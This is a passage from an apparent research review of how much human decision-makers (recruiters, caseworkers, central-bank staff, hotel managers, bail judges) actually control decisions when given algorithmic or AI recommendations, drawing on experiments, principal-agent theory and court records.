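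A third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants paid little attention to either AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades, but participants with AI earned no more than those without it. Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning.

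The AI's bias still affected the results. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also increased discrimination against Italian applicants.

The Commission's own summaries make different points about these findings. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true, because a small push adds up if it always goes the same way. Suppose participants choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs without AI and in 47 with it. The AI has changed only about one choice in 20, and each participant might make 12 choices without noticing any influence, but the group has gone from favouring women to favouring men. (These figures are invented.)

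This experiment comes closer than the others to distinguishing people who weigh an AI's advice from people who hand it the decision. Before seeing any applicants, participants had said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. People who had handed their decisions to the AI would no longer act on their preferences, so participants probably rarely handed over their decisions entirely.

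That is not very reassuring, because some of the preferences were discriminatory. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. An overseer who uses her own judgement can correct an AI's bias or replace it with her own. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of people they already preferred.

The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. If their employer had told them to follow the AI, they might therefore have agreed with it much more often than they did in the experiment. The interviewees asked for more guidance on when to override an AI, and pointed out that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

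### Caseworkers and a chatbot

For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average, and their work includes helping people on low incomes apply for benefits such as SNAP, a food assistance programme. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment.

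A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance so they could set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot, from 53% to 100%. Nobody told the caseworkers how accurate the chatbot was or whether their own answers were right.

Caseworkers were right 49% of the time without a chatbot, 57% with one that was 53–73% accurate, 73% with one that was 80–93% accurate, and 76% with one that was 96–100% accurate. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off an "underreliance plateau", because caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots would have done much better by copying every answer.

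They also compared right and wrong suggestions on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong one. The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly. The last column is the third figure minus the first, calculated like the influence effect.

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 30% | 75% | 85% | 56 points |
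| Medium (11) | 22% | 54% | 79% | 57 points |
| Hard (20) | 13% | 22% | 68% | 55 points |

The chatbot's suggestions made about the same difference on easy questions, which three quarters of caseworkers could answer alone, as on hard ones. This suggests that caseworkers were not weighing the suggestions against their own knowledge, because they would then have depended on them less when they knew more. The evidence is tentative because there were only four easy questions, but other results fit. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and they agreed with good and bad chatbots at similar rates. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04).

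A very simple model reproduces the main results fairly well. Suppose caseworkers copied the chatbot on a random 55% of questions and answered the rest from their own knowledge, with 49% accuracy. If the chatbot's accuracy is set at the middle of each range, caseworkers would be right 57% of the time with a poor chatbot, 70% with a medium one and 76% with a very good one. The actual figures were 57%, 73% and 76%.

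This doesn't prove that caseworkers copied without thinking, because they might have tried to judge every suggestion but been unable to tell good ones from bad ones. The trial varied the AI's accuracy without telling them, so a lack of response may mean that they couldn't detect the change. Adding a group that was told its chatbot's accuracy would help show which explanation is right.

Response times also don't show whether caseworkers read each question as carefully with the chatbot as without it. The median time per question was about the same, 37 seconds with the chatbot and 38 without. But the chatbot's suggestions appeared gradually, as if someone were typing, so caseworkers may have spent part of that time waiting.

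Even when the chatbot was always right, the caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, so they must have rejected many correct suggestions. The same people therefore showed both overreliance and underreliance, possibly for the same reason.

This trial is unusually realistic because the participants worked in the field the questions were about. But nonprofit caseworkers only give guidance, and government staff approve or refuse applications for benefits. A caseworker who wrongly tells a client that she doesn't qualify may still determine the outcome, because the client might never apply.

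### Central-bank staff

In *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance on 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its staff. The bank regulates insurers and other financial firms. Participants chose either to answer questions about an insurer's annual financial report or to analyse a large set of insurance data. The researchers then randomly gave some of them an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

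| Task | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding documents | Average quality score | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Understanding documents | Average time taken | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Analysing data | Average score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |

The AI helped people understand documents faster and better, especially people who had done badly on a similar task beforehand. It made people worse at analysing data and did not save them a significant amount of time. The groups in the data task also had different tools, because only the people without AI received a spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables.

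The trial measured the quality of the work, not whose judgement it reflected. The score for data analysis may have been lower because staff accepted wrong answers from the assistant, or because they struggled to get useful ones. To find out, researchers would have to compare what the assistant wrote with what each employee submitted. Even that comparison would be of limited use, because the tasks involved few real choices. Reading a report and calculating a figure are steps towards a decision about an insurer, which someone else at the bank might make.

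The staff, like the executives, may not be typical of their colleagues. They had all volunteered for an AI trial, and people who expect a tool to help them may be more likely both to volunteer and to rely on the tool.

### Recruiting people who decide

Senior leaders are hard to recruit because they are few and busy. Rønning advertised on social media and through professional networks, and asked participants to pass the invitation on. By the original closing date in mid-August, 94 eligible leaders had taken part. Keeping the trial open for another two and a half weeks added eight. A researcher who needs 800 leaders can't recruit them this way, and leaders who respond to a post about AI may be unusually interested in it.

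Some researchers study students in place of managers and officials. Board Agenda's *Why insecure leaders trust algorithms over advisers* (2019) describes three experiments in which the psychologist Ingvild Müller Seljeseth asked more than 500 business students to answer as leaders would. In one task, they estimated the number of peas in a jar. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin studied how cadets at the US Military Academy respond to algorithmic advice in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Cadets are a sensible choice for studying future officers, but neither they nor business students have spent years living with the results of their decisions.

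When researchers do find leaders, they usually have to rely on what participants say about their own jobs. Rønning's trial was anonymous, so nobody could check these claims. Participants qualified if they said that leading, coordinating or directing other people had formally been part of their job for a year or more, which covers both a chief executive and someone who draws up a weekly rota for two colleagues.

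A trial can miss an effect on managers if some participants are wrongly counted as managers. Suppose earlier advice raises the share of real managers who choose option C by 20 percentage points and has no effect on other people. If a quarter of the participants are not managers, the average effect falls to 15 points, and the trial needs almost 80% more people to detect it. Researchers could reduce the problem by recruiting through employers, who know what their staff do, but participants might then worry that their boss will see their answers.

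Invented cases remove much of what makes real decisions difficult. A manager who continues a failing project has often championed it herself, and if she stopped it, she would be embarrassed and her team might lose their jobs. Rønning's participants had never heard of the project and lost nothing by abandoning it. They might resist the AI's bad advice more easily than the manager, who might welcome an excuse to continue. The participants also had no information beyond what was on the page, and private information is one of the best reasons to overrule an algorithm.

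The participants who received AI advice also worked alone. In an organisation, a director might receive a paper from an analyst who consulted a chat assistant, discuss it with the finance team and then approve it. She may not know that an AI was involved. An experiment that gives the AI's advice straight to the director tests a situation she seldom meets, and it leaves out the analyst, who decides how much of the advice to pass on. In the experiment with executives, one group talked to colleagues and the other to ChatGPT. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend asking the AI first and then discussing its answer with a team, but none of their participants did both.

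A job title doesn't show who controls a decision. A head of department might sign off on 50 decisions a week that her deputies have already made, while a junior specialist with no formal authority writes the recommendation that nobody questions. If the head takes part in an experiment and weighs the AI's advice carefully, researchers learn little about those 50 decisions. If the specialist copies the AI, the effect could be large, but a study of managers would exclude her. Researchers could ask participants about the last few proposals they disagreed with and what happened to them, and check the answers against the organisation's records. If a leader's objections have never changed an outcome, she may not control the decisions made in her name.

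## Formal and practical authority in economic theory

A head of department who signs whatever her deputies propose has the right to decide but little control over the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this with a model in which practical authority depends on who has the information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she has good reason not to if he knows much more than she does and they want roughly the same thing.

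### A director and her deputy

Suppose the director of a benefits office can adopt one of several new ways of checking claims, or leave things as they are. Her deputy researches the options. Economists call the director the principal and the deputy the agent. At first, neither can tell the options apart, and some would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick one at random.

The director's favourite option is worth *B* to her, and the deputy's favourite is worth *b* to him. Their favourites may differ, because he also cares about his career and workload. On average, his favourite is worth α*B* to her and hers is worth β*b* to him. α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean their interests are better aligned.

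Both of them then investigate. The director has probability *E* of learning what every option is worth, and the deputy has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. If the director is informed, she picks her favourite whatever the deputy proposes. If only the deputy is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because α*B* is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing changes.

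The deputy therefore has practical authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the director has formal authority over every decision. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, the director's judgement settles 20% of decisions, the deputy's settles 64%, and in the other 16% the office carries on as before.

She has good reason to approve his proposals because, as in Raz's argument for deference, she does better by following him than by choosing for herself. However, she also decided how much to find out.

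### Why a boss might do better to know less

The deputy benefits from his research only if the director doesn't overrule him, so his gain from being informed is (1 − *E*)*b*. The more she investigates, the less reason he has to investigate.

For example, suppose his effort falls at the same rate as his chance of getting his way, so that *e* = 1 − *E*, and α is 0.8. The last column of the table shows the director's average payoff as a percentage of *B*, before subtracting the cost of her own research.

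| Director informed | Deputy informed | Director settles it | Deputy settles it | No change | Value to the director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 64% | 16% | 71 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 70 |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 4% | 16% | 83 |

A director who is informed 50% of the time instead of 20% has much more control but is slightly worse off, even if her research costs nothing. She picks the best option more often, but when she finds nothing, her deputy is less likely to have found anything either.

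A director with many deputies has less time to look into each proposal, so *E* falls and the deputies gain practical authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run organisation always overloads its managers to some extent. It takes on more subordinates than would be worthwhile if their effort stayed the same, because subordinates work harder when their boss is too busy to interfere much. A manager couldn't achieve this by promising to spend less time at work, since she could always come back and check. Urgency also makes her more likely to approve a proposal without looking into it.

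The director gains (1 − α*e*)*B* from checking, so she gains less when the deputy's interests are closer to hers. If the deputy is informed 80% of the time, she gains 60% of *B* when α is 0.5, but only 28% when α is 0.9. She will therefore check a deputy whose interests are close to hers less often, which gives him more practical authority and more reason to do his research. She also loses less when his choice prevails.

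The director could go further and give the deputy the formal right to decide. His gain from being informed rises to (1 − β*E*)*b*, because she can no longer overrule him, but she must accept his choice even when she knows of a better one. Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to delegate decisions that matter more to the subordinate than to them, that they trust the subordinate to make, or that they know little about.

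### Replacing the boss's research with an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that owns an AI. Once developed, the AI identifies the organisation's favourite option with probability *E* at no further cost. A human employee still has to work to learn anything. The organisation decides in advance whether the AI or the employee has the final say.

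If the AI has the final say, the employee's research matters only when the AI finds nothing. His gain from being informed is again (1 − *E*)*b*, so the table also describes this organisation, with the AI in the director's place. The organisation gets 80 without an AI but only 70 with one that finds the best option half the time, because the employee then does half as much work. Athey and colleagues compare him to a driver who falls asleep at the wheel. In this example, the AI has to find the best option more than 75% of the time to be better than no AI.

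Leaving the employee in charge can limit the damage. Suppose β is 0.5, meaning the AI's choice is worth half as much to him as his own. If the AI succeeds half the time, he is informed 75% of the time when he is in charge, compared with 50% when the AI has the final say, and the organisation gets 72.5 instead of 70. But if *E* is at least as high as α, the AI should always have the final say, because it is then worth at least as much to the organisation as a perfectly informed employee.

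An organisation might also choose a less reliable AI than it could build, so that its employees keep working. Athey and colleagues describe a case for an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options that the employee dislikes. An employee who hates paperwork would research the alternatives harder if the AI always suggested the option with more paperwork. An antagonistic AI makes sense only if the employee has the final say and the bias hurts the employee much more than it hurts the organisation.

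These results depend on how much effort people withdraw. The example assumes that an employee without an AI always finds his favourite option. If he found it only 60% of the time, and his effort fell in the same proportion as before, every improvement in the AI would benefit the organisation. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that a better AI is always worth having if the employee's effort responds weakly enough, or if his interests differ enough from the organisation's.

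In the experiments on effort, the fact-checkers did little harm by trying less, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters reportedly made worse decisions with a better AI. This is the danger described in the theory, but the result doesn't show that a typical employer would gain by buying worse software.

### When the adviser is software

In most of the offices described so far, a human officer has formal authority and an AI advises. The officer is in the director's position and the AI in the deputy's, and some of Aghion and Tirole's assumptions no longer hold.

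Overruling software doesn't make it less likely to have an answer, so *e* no longer depends on *E*. Suppose an AI has an answer 80% of the time and α is still 0.8. If the officer raises her own chance of being informed from 20% to 50%, the value of her decisions rises from 71 to 82. With a human deputy, it fell to 70. An overloaded director might get more work out of her deputy, but overloading an officer doesn't make her software more likely to have an answer.

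However, her gain from checking is still (1 − α*e*)*B*, which shrinks as the AI improves. If α and *e* are both 0.95, she gains only about 10% of *B* by checking. She may reasonably stop reading files. If she does, practical authority passes to whoever built the system, even though nobody has changed the rules about who decides.

Aghion and Tirole also assume that an uninformed deputy says so, because a blind guess could be disastrous for him too. A chat assistant may give an answer whether or not it has good grounds for one, as in the film experiments. An officer who can't tell an informed answer from a guess may do worse by accepting every answer than by making no change. The model also leaves out the drawbacks of overruling, such as blame if things go wrong.

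Finally, software has no career to advance, but the business interests of the company that designs it can affect what it recommends.

### Exaggerated recommendations in hotels

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a company that recommends room prices to hotels. They had about 14 months of data from nine hotels, with almost six million observations of prices and recommendations. Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, but had to open another screen to enter their own price.

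The recommended price for a given room and date changed about every seven days, while managers changed the actual price only about every 35 days. When they did change it, they set it exactly equal to the recommendation in 67% of cases in the full data, and in 84% of cases where the previous price had matched the recommendation. When managers set a price by hand, the actual price changed by about 0.72% on average for each 1% change in the recommendation.

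Garcia and colleagues attribute this pattern to the effort of changing prices. Reviewing a price takes a manager's time, while running the algorithm costs almost nothing. The company advertises how much its clients' revenue has grown, so it wants managers to update prices more often than they find worthwhile. It can prompt them to do so by exaggerating its recommendations. If the best price has risen by 10%, a recommendation to raise the current price by 12% is more likely to get a busy manager's attention, but if she copies it, the price ends up too high.

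They estimate that the recommendations exaggerate price changes by a factor of 1.2. This is lower than the factor of about 1.39 (1 divided by 0.72) that the average response of 0.72% might suggest, because managers tend to enter their own prices when their information contradicts the recommendation, which makes the response look weaker.

The researchers did not have access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from a model that assumes managers know how large it is. Managers who only partly followed honest advice, as people do in judge-advisor experiments, could also respond by less than 1%. The evidence that managers find it costly to change prices is stronger than the evidence that the company exaggerates.

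According to the same model, managers could obtain valuable information of their own but rarely did. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced expected losses from wrong prices by only 1–2%. Letting the algorithm set prices would have reduced them by 4–36%, depending on the hotel, mostly because prices would have changed more often.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that the machines hold real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because processing information is so much harder for the managers. That fits the days when a manager clicked "accept", but on most days nobody changed the price, so the algorithm's latest estimate had no effect.

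Exaggeration also makes the usual measures of advice-taking misleading. Suppose a manager knows that the recommendations exaggerate by a fifth, so she cuts every recommended change by a sixth. When the algorithm's estimate is a 10% rise, it recommends 12% and she raises the price by 10%. Her agreement rate is zero and her weight of advice is 0.83, even though the algorithm's estimate determines every price.

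### Advice that is safe to follow halfway

A designer who expects people to ignore some recommendations may also have honest reasons to change the advice. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) study sequential decisions, such as successive choices about a patient's treatment. They assume that at each step the person follows the algorithm with probability θ, which they call the adherence level, and otherwise does what she would have done without it.

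In their main two-step example, the algorithm first recommends something new, which brings a small immediate gain but works out well only if the person also follows the next recommendation. They suggest that the new option could be a treatment a doctor isn't used to prescribing. If she starts it and then falls back on her old habits, the result is bad.

With one choice of numbers, the doctor's usual practice is worth 0.50 and following the algorithm every time is worth 0.55. The value of following it with probability θ is

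0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

If she follows 90% of the recommendations, this comes to 0.455, which is worse than ignoring the algorithm completely. At 50% it is 0.275. The results are poor because 9% of patients in the first case and 25% in the second get the new treatment with the old follow-up. A designer who wants the best results should recommend her usual practice unless she follows the algorithm more than 95% of the time.

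Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to calculate the best recommendations for any adherence level. They also give an example in which partial adherence helps, because the person's plan and the algorithm's plan are both flawed and a mixture does better than either.

These are mathematical examples, and the basic version assumes that θ stays the same whatever the algorithm recommends. But in the hotels, managers were more likely to act on large recommended changes, so a designer who treated adherence as fixed could choose the wrong advice.

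If a designer adapts an algorithm's advice to what they expect a person to accept, a high agreement rate may mean that the person is influencing the algorithm. For example, a doctor might agree with every recommendation because the designer expected her to reject anything unfamiliar and left it out.

### How citizens see it

Citizens are principals too, because officials act on their behalf, but citizens can investigate very little for themselves. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal-agent theory, the wider field to which Aghion and Tirole's model belongs, to governments' use of AI. They argue that the theory's standard assumptions still apply. An AI can't shirk, but biased training data or a badly defined goal can lead it away from what the government wants. The theory's explanation of why principals need to monitor agents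 therefore still applies, but its explanation of how to motivate them does not.

They warn that officials may be unable to understand how an AI reaches its decisions and may become unable to work without it, and that citizens may be unable to challenge it. In the model's terms, when an office dismisses its experts, the remaining officials find it harder to inform themselves, so *E* falls and is difficult to raise again.

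To see how people react to these risks, the researchers surveyed 1,198 people in the UK. Each read three short descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare benefits and bail. Each description randomly featured human officials, an AI and its advantages, or an AI with the same advantages and one of the three risks. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the government and how much they felt people were losing control over its decisions.

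| Description | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI that nobody can challenge effectively | 5.36 |
| AI that nobody can understand | 5.43 |
| AI that the government can't do without | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71, even though people felt less in control. Also reading about any of the risks brought trust below the level for human officials, and about two thirds of participants then wanted the government to use less AI.

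The experiment measures citizens' perceptions and doesn't show who controls decisions in any real office. The descriptions were hypothetical, and some were strongly worded. In the tax scenario with an AI that nobody can challenge, participants read about overworked officials who sign assessments without reviewing them and about the resulting "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No participants read about officials who sign human clerks' work without reviewing it, so it is unclear how much of the reaction was to AI and how much was to the lack of review.

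### What the theory says to measure

Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that practical authority is hard to measure. They suggest looking at how many people each boss supervises, whose interests decisions serve, whom others in the organisation court, and how often bosses overrule their subordinates.

In the model, counting overrides can mislead about who makes the decisions. Suppose two directors each have a deputy who is informed 80% of the time. The first director is informed 20% of the time and shares her deputy's favourite option in 60% of cases. The second is informed 80% of the time and shares her deputy's favourite in 90%. Both overrule 8% of proposals (0.2 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.1), but the first director's deputy settles 64% of decisions and the second's only 16%. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate may not propose something he expects his boss to reject, which makes overrides even rarer.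 Software can also make overrides rarer if its designer adapts the advice to what people will accept.

The quality of the outcomes doesn't show who made the decisions either. In the earlier table, the director gets almost the same value when she is informed 50% of the time as when she is informed 20% of the time, but the deputy's share of decisions falls from 64% to 25% as she becomes better informed.

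Researchers therefore need to measure what the decision-maker knows before she sees the recommendation, and how much work she did to learn it. In a benefits office, they could ask officers for a provisional ruling on a random set of claims. For half of these claims, they would tell the officers beforehand that a recommendation will follow, and for the other half that none will. They would also record how much work the officers do on each file.

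Her provisional rulings on claims that will get no recommendation show how well she can judge a claim when the decision is up to her. Her provisional rulings on claims that will get one show how well informed she is in practice when she can rely on the model. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on the first kind of claim and 60% on the second. Expecting advice has then lowered her accuracy by ten percentage points before she has seen any. Her final rulings could still be more accurate than ever, because the model's recommendations would compensate for the drop.

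## Observing who decides in courts, agencies and ministries

Outside experiments, the override rate is usually the easiest figure to obtain. It is the share of cases in which the decision differs from the recommendation, and any office that stores both can calculate it.

### What 40 overrides in 1,000 cases can mean

Suppose a benefits officer receives recommendations on 1,000 claims and overrides 40. She may have checked all 1,000 and agreed with the other 960 recommendations. Or she may have checked only the 40 claims where something on the front page looked odd, and accepted the other 960 recommendations without reading them. Her override rate is 4% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many claims she judged herself.

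We don't know what she would have decided without the model. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) calls this the "default decision" and points out that nobody observes it when a judge agrees with the recommendation.

The office could calculate the recommendation for 100 randomly chosen claims but hide it from the officer. If her rulings match the hidden recommendations 96% of the time, seeing them makes little difference to her rulings. If the match falls to 75%, the recommendations are changing about a fifth of her rulings, either because they persuade her or because she signs without reading.

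The office could also hide each recommendation until she has entered a first ruling. Suppose her first rulings differ from the model's on 200 claims and her final rulings differ on 40. Then she changed her ruling to match the model's on 160 claims. However, entering a first ruling forces her to open the file, so the office would learn how she works under the new procedure, not how she worked before.

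Review times are easier to collect. A median of four seconds per file would show that an official hadn't read most of the files, although long times are only weak evidence of careful reading.

Finally, the office could check how the overridden cases turned out. If 30 of her 40 overrides proved right, she can spot real errors, but she may have missed many others among the 960 recommendations she approved. A colleague could decide a random 100 of those 960 cases again without seeing the recommendation or her ruling. If he found plain errors in five of her approvals, there would probably be plain errors in about 48 of the 960.

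Often the outcome can be observed only when the decision goes one way. A claim that the office pays may later turn out to be fraudulent, but nobody learns whether a refused claimant was honest. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it complicates studies of whether judges override risk scores wisely.

### One judge in Wisconsin

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. Many courts first give the judge a risk score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal record to rate the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime, each from one to six. It also uses them to flag a risk of violence. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation is either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to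 get out, or a signature bond, which is a promise to return.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial there. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The numbers ran in sequence and prosecutors could not see them in advance, so nobody could steer a case into one group. A single judge decided all the cases. In the first year there were 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first, and Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

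*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared those decisions with the recommendations, including the ones the judge never saw. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's 2024 preprint.

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
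| Cash bail, when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases when he did not see it, and showing him the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. An auditor with ordinary court records would have only the right-hand column, where he agreed in three quarters of cases, and might wrongly conclude that the PSA guided most of his decisions.

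The table also shows how the recommendation could change decisions without changing the overall rate of cash bail. The judge imposed cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and slightly less often when it did not, and the two changes nearly cancelled out, so a study of only the overall rate would have missed both. Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

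The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation, but not the recommendation's content. It therefore can't measure the influence effect, which compares decisions on the same case under opposite recommendations. It does measure the effect of receiving advice compared with receiving none, which is what a court needs to know before it buys a risk score.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

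To find out whether the PSA improved the judge's decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. The judge could give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or he could demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Mistakes of the second kind cannot be observed, because nobody knows how a defendant who faced cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

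Randomisation avoids this problem because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If a larger share of these people get a signature bond when the judge sees the PSA, the share facing unnecessary cash bail falls by the same amount. Researchers can therefore work out the change in this kind of mistake without knowing how common it is.

The preliminary counts from Imai and colleagues show how this works for new crimes. The share of all defendants who got a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% with the PSA withheld and 53.1% with it shown, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. The share who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. In total, mistakes fell by just under two percentage points.

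That is well within chance, since a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for defendants' characteristics and found no significant improvement in any of their outcomes. A modest improvement or harm remains possible. The method also assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told them their scores and this frightened them into turning up.

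The PSA never decided a case by itself, so its accuracy is harder to estimate. Where it recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, we don't know what would have happened under a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst accuracy consistent with the data. They still concluded that following the PSA automatically would lead to more unnecessary cash bail, because it recommended cash in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

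Whether the judge or the PSA is better overall depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in violence. For missed court dates, they favour the judge only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a missed date.

The Dane County judge also had information that the researchers lacked, such as what lawyers told him about a defendant's job and family. In a later trial in four Utah counties, according to *Triage Score* (2026), judges made the first release decision from paper files, without a live hearing, so the researchers could see everything the judges saw. The researchers could in principle give the same file to another judge without the score, which would come close to showing the missing default decision.

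### Kentucky's judges override and follow

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the 2011 Kentucky bail law before Albright did. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that the median judge granted the recommended release without money bail to only 37% of defendants with low or moderate risk ratings.

Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, although that override rate alone would suggest it had little effect. If a judge granted lenient bail to 28% of defendants before the law and 37% after it, for example, she would still override most recommendations, but the law would have changed nine decisions in every 100.

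The influence also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports Stevenson's finding that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Anyone who measured the effect in 2012 and assumed it would last would have badly overstated the long-term effect.

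The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released before trial rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. A recommendation can change a judge's bail decision without changing whether the defendant is jailed, since some defendants newly excused from bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway.

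Kentucky records each defendant's bail conditions and whether they were released, so these figures have no missing outcomes. But they show only whether the recommendation changed decisions, not whether it improved them.

Old court files sometimes contain a natural version of the planted-error test. Sentencing guidelines give judges a recommended sentence, which officials sometimes miscalculated. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which found that recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences judges passed, although nothing about the crime justified the difference.

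### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release, more than half of its recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

Judges still responded to the algorithm. Its recommendation switched from release to detention when a defendant's score for new crimes passed a cut-off, and release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at that cut-off. Defendants just above and just below it are very similar, so the drop approximates the influence effect for those cases. However, the risk rating on the judge's report also rose from 5 to 6 at the cut-off, and some judges may have responded to the rating instead.

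Checking whether the overrides were wise is harder, because a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct among those she releases, even if she is no better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest scores.

That brings back the selective labels problem, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained. The researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Suppose that, among low-scoring defendants, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. Extending the line suggests that a judge who released all of them would see 14%, and that is the estimate for the algorithm. A real judge with the same overall release rate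 and 16% misconduct would have done worse by two points. (These figures are invented.)

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

The results depend on how reliably one can extend the line. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with straight and curved lines, and when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge. Without the rota, they could have concluded only that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was between 0% and 98%, because they would have had to allow for the possibility that every detained defendant would have behaved well, or that every one would have behaved badly.

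The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the override rate would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of private information. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

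A judge who overrides an algorithm's advice controls the outcome even when the override does harm. The finding that most judges override badly is therefore evidence that they have some practical authority, though it is also a reason to ask whether they should have it.

Some overrides, however, began with a pretrial services officer, who recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. A judge who followed the officer would appear in the records as having overruled the algorithm, when she may have deferred to the officer. The hearings lasted less than five minutes and judges had usually decided beforehand from the written report, so what the officer put in it could greatly affect the decision.

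These findings seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the algorithm. Differences in how the studies measured performance may partly explain this. The Dane County study penalized the PSA for recommending cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they evaluated their algorithm only on which defendants it selected for release. The Dane County trial also included only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

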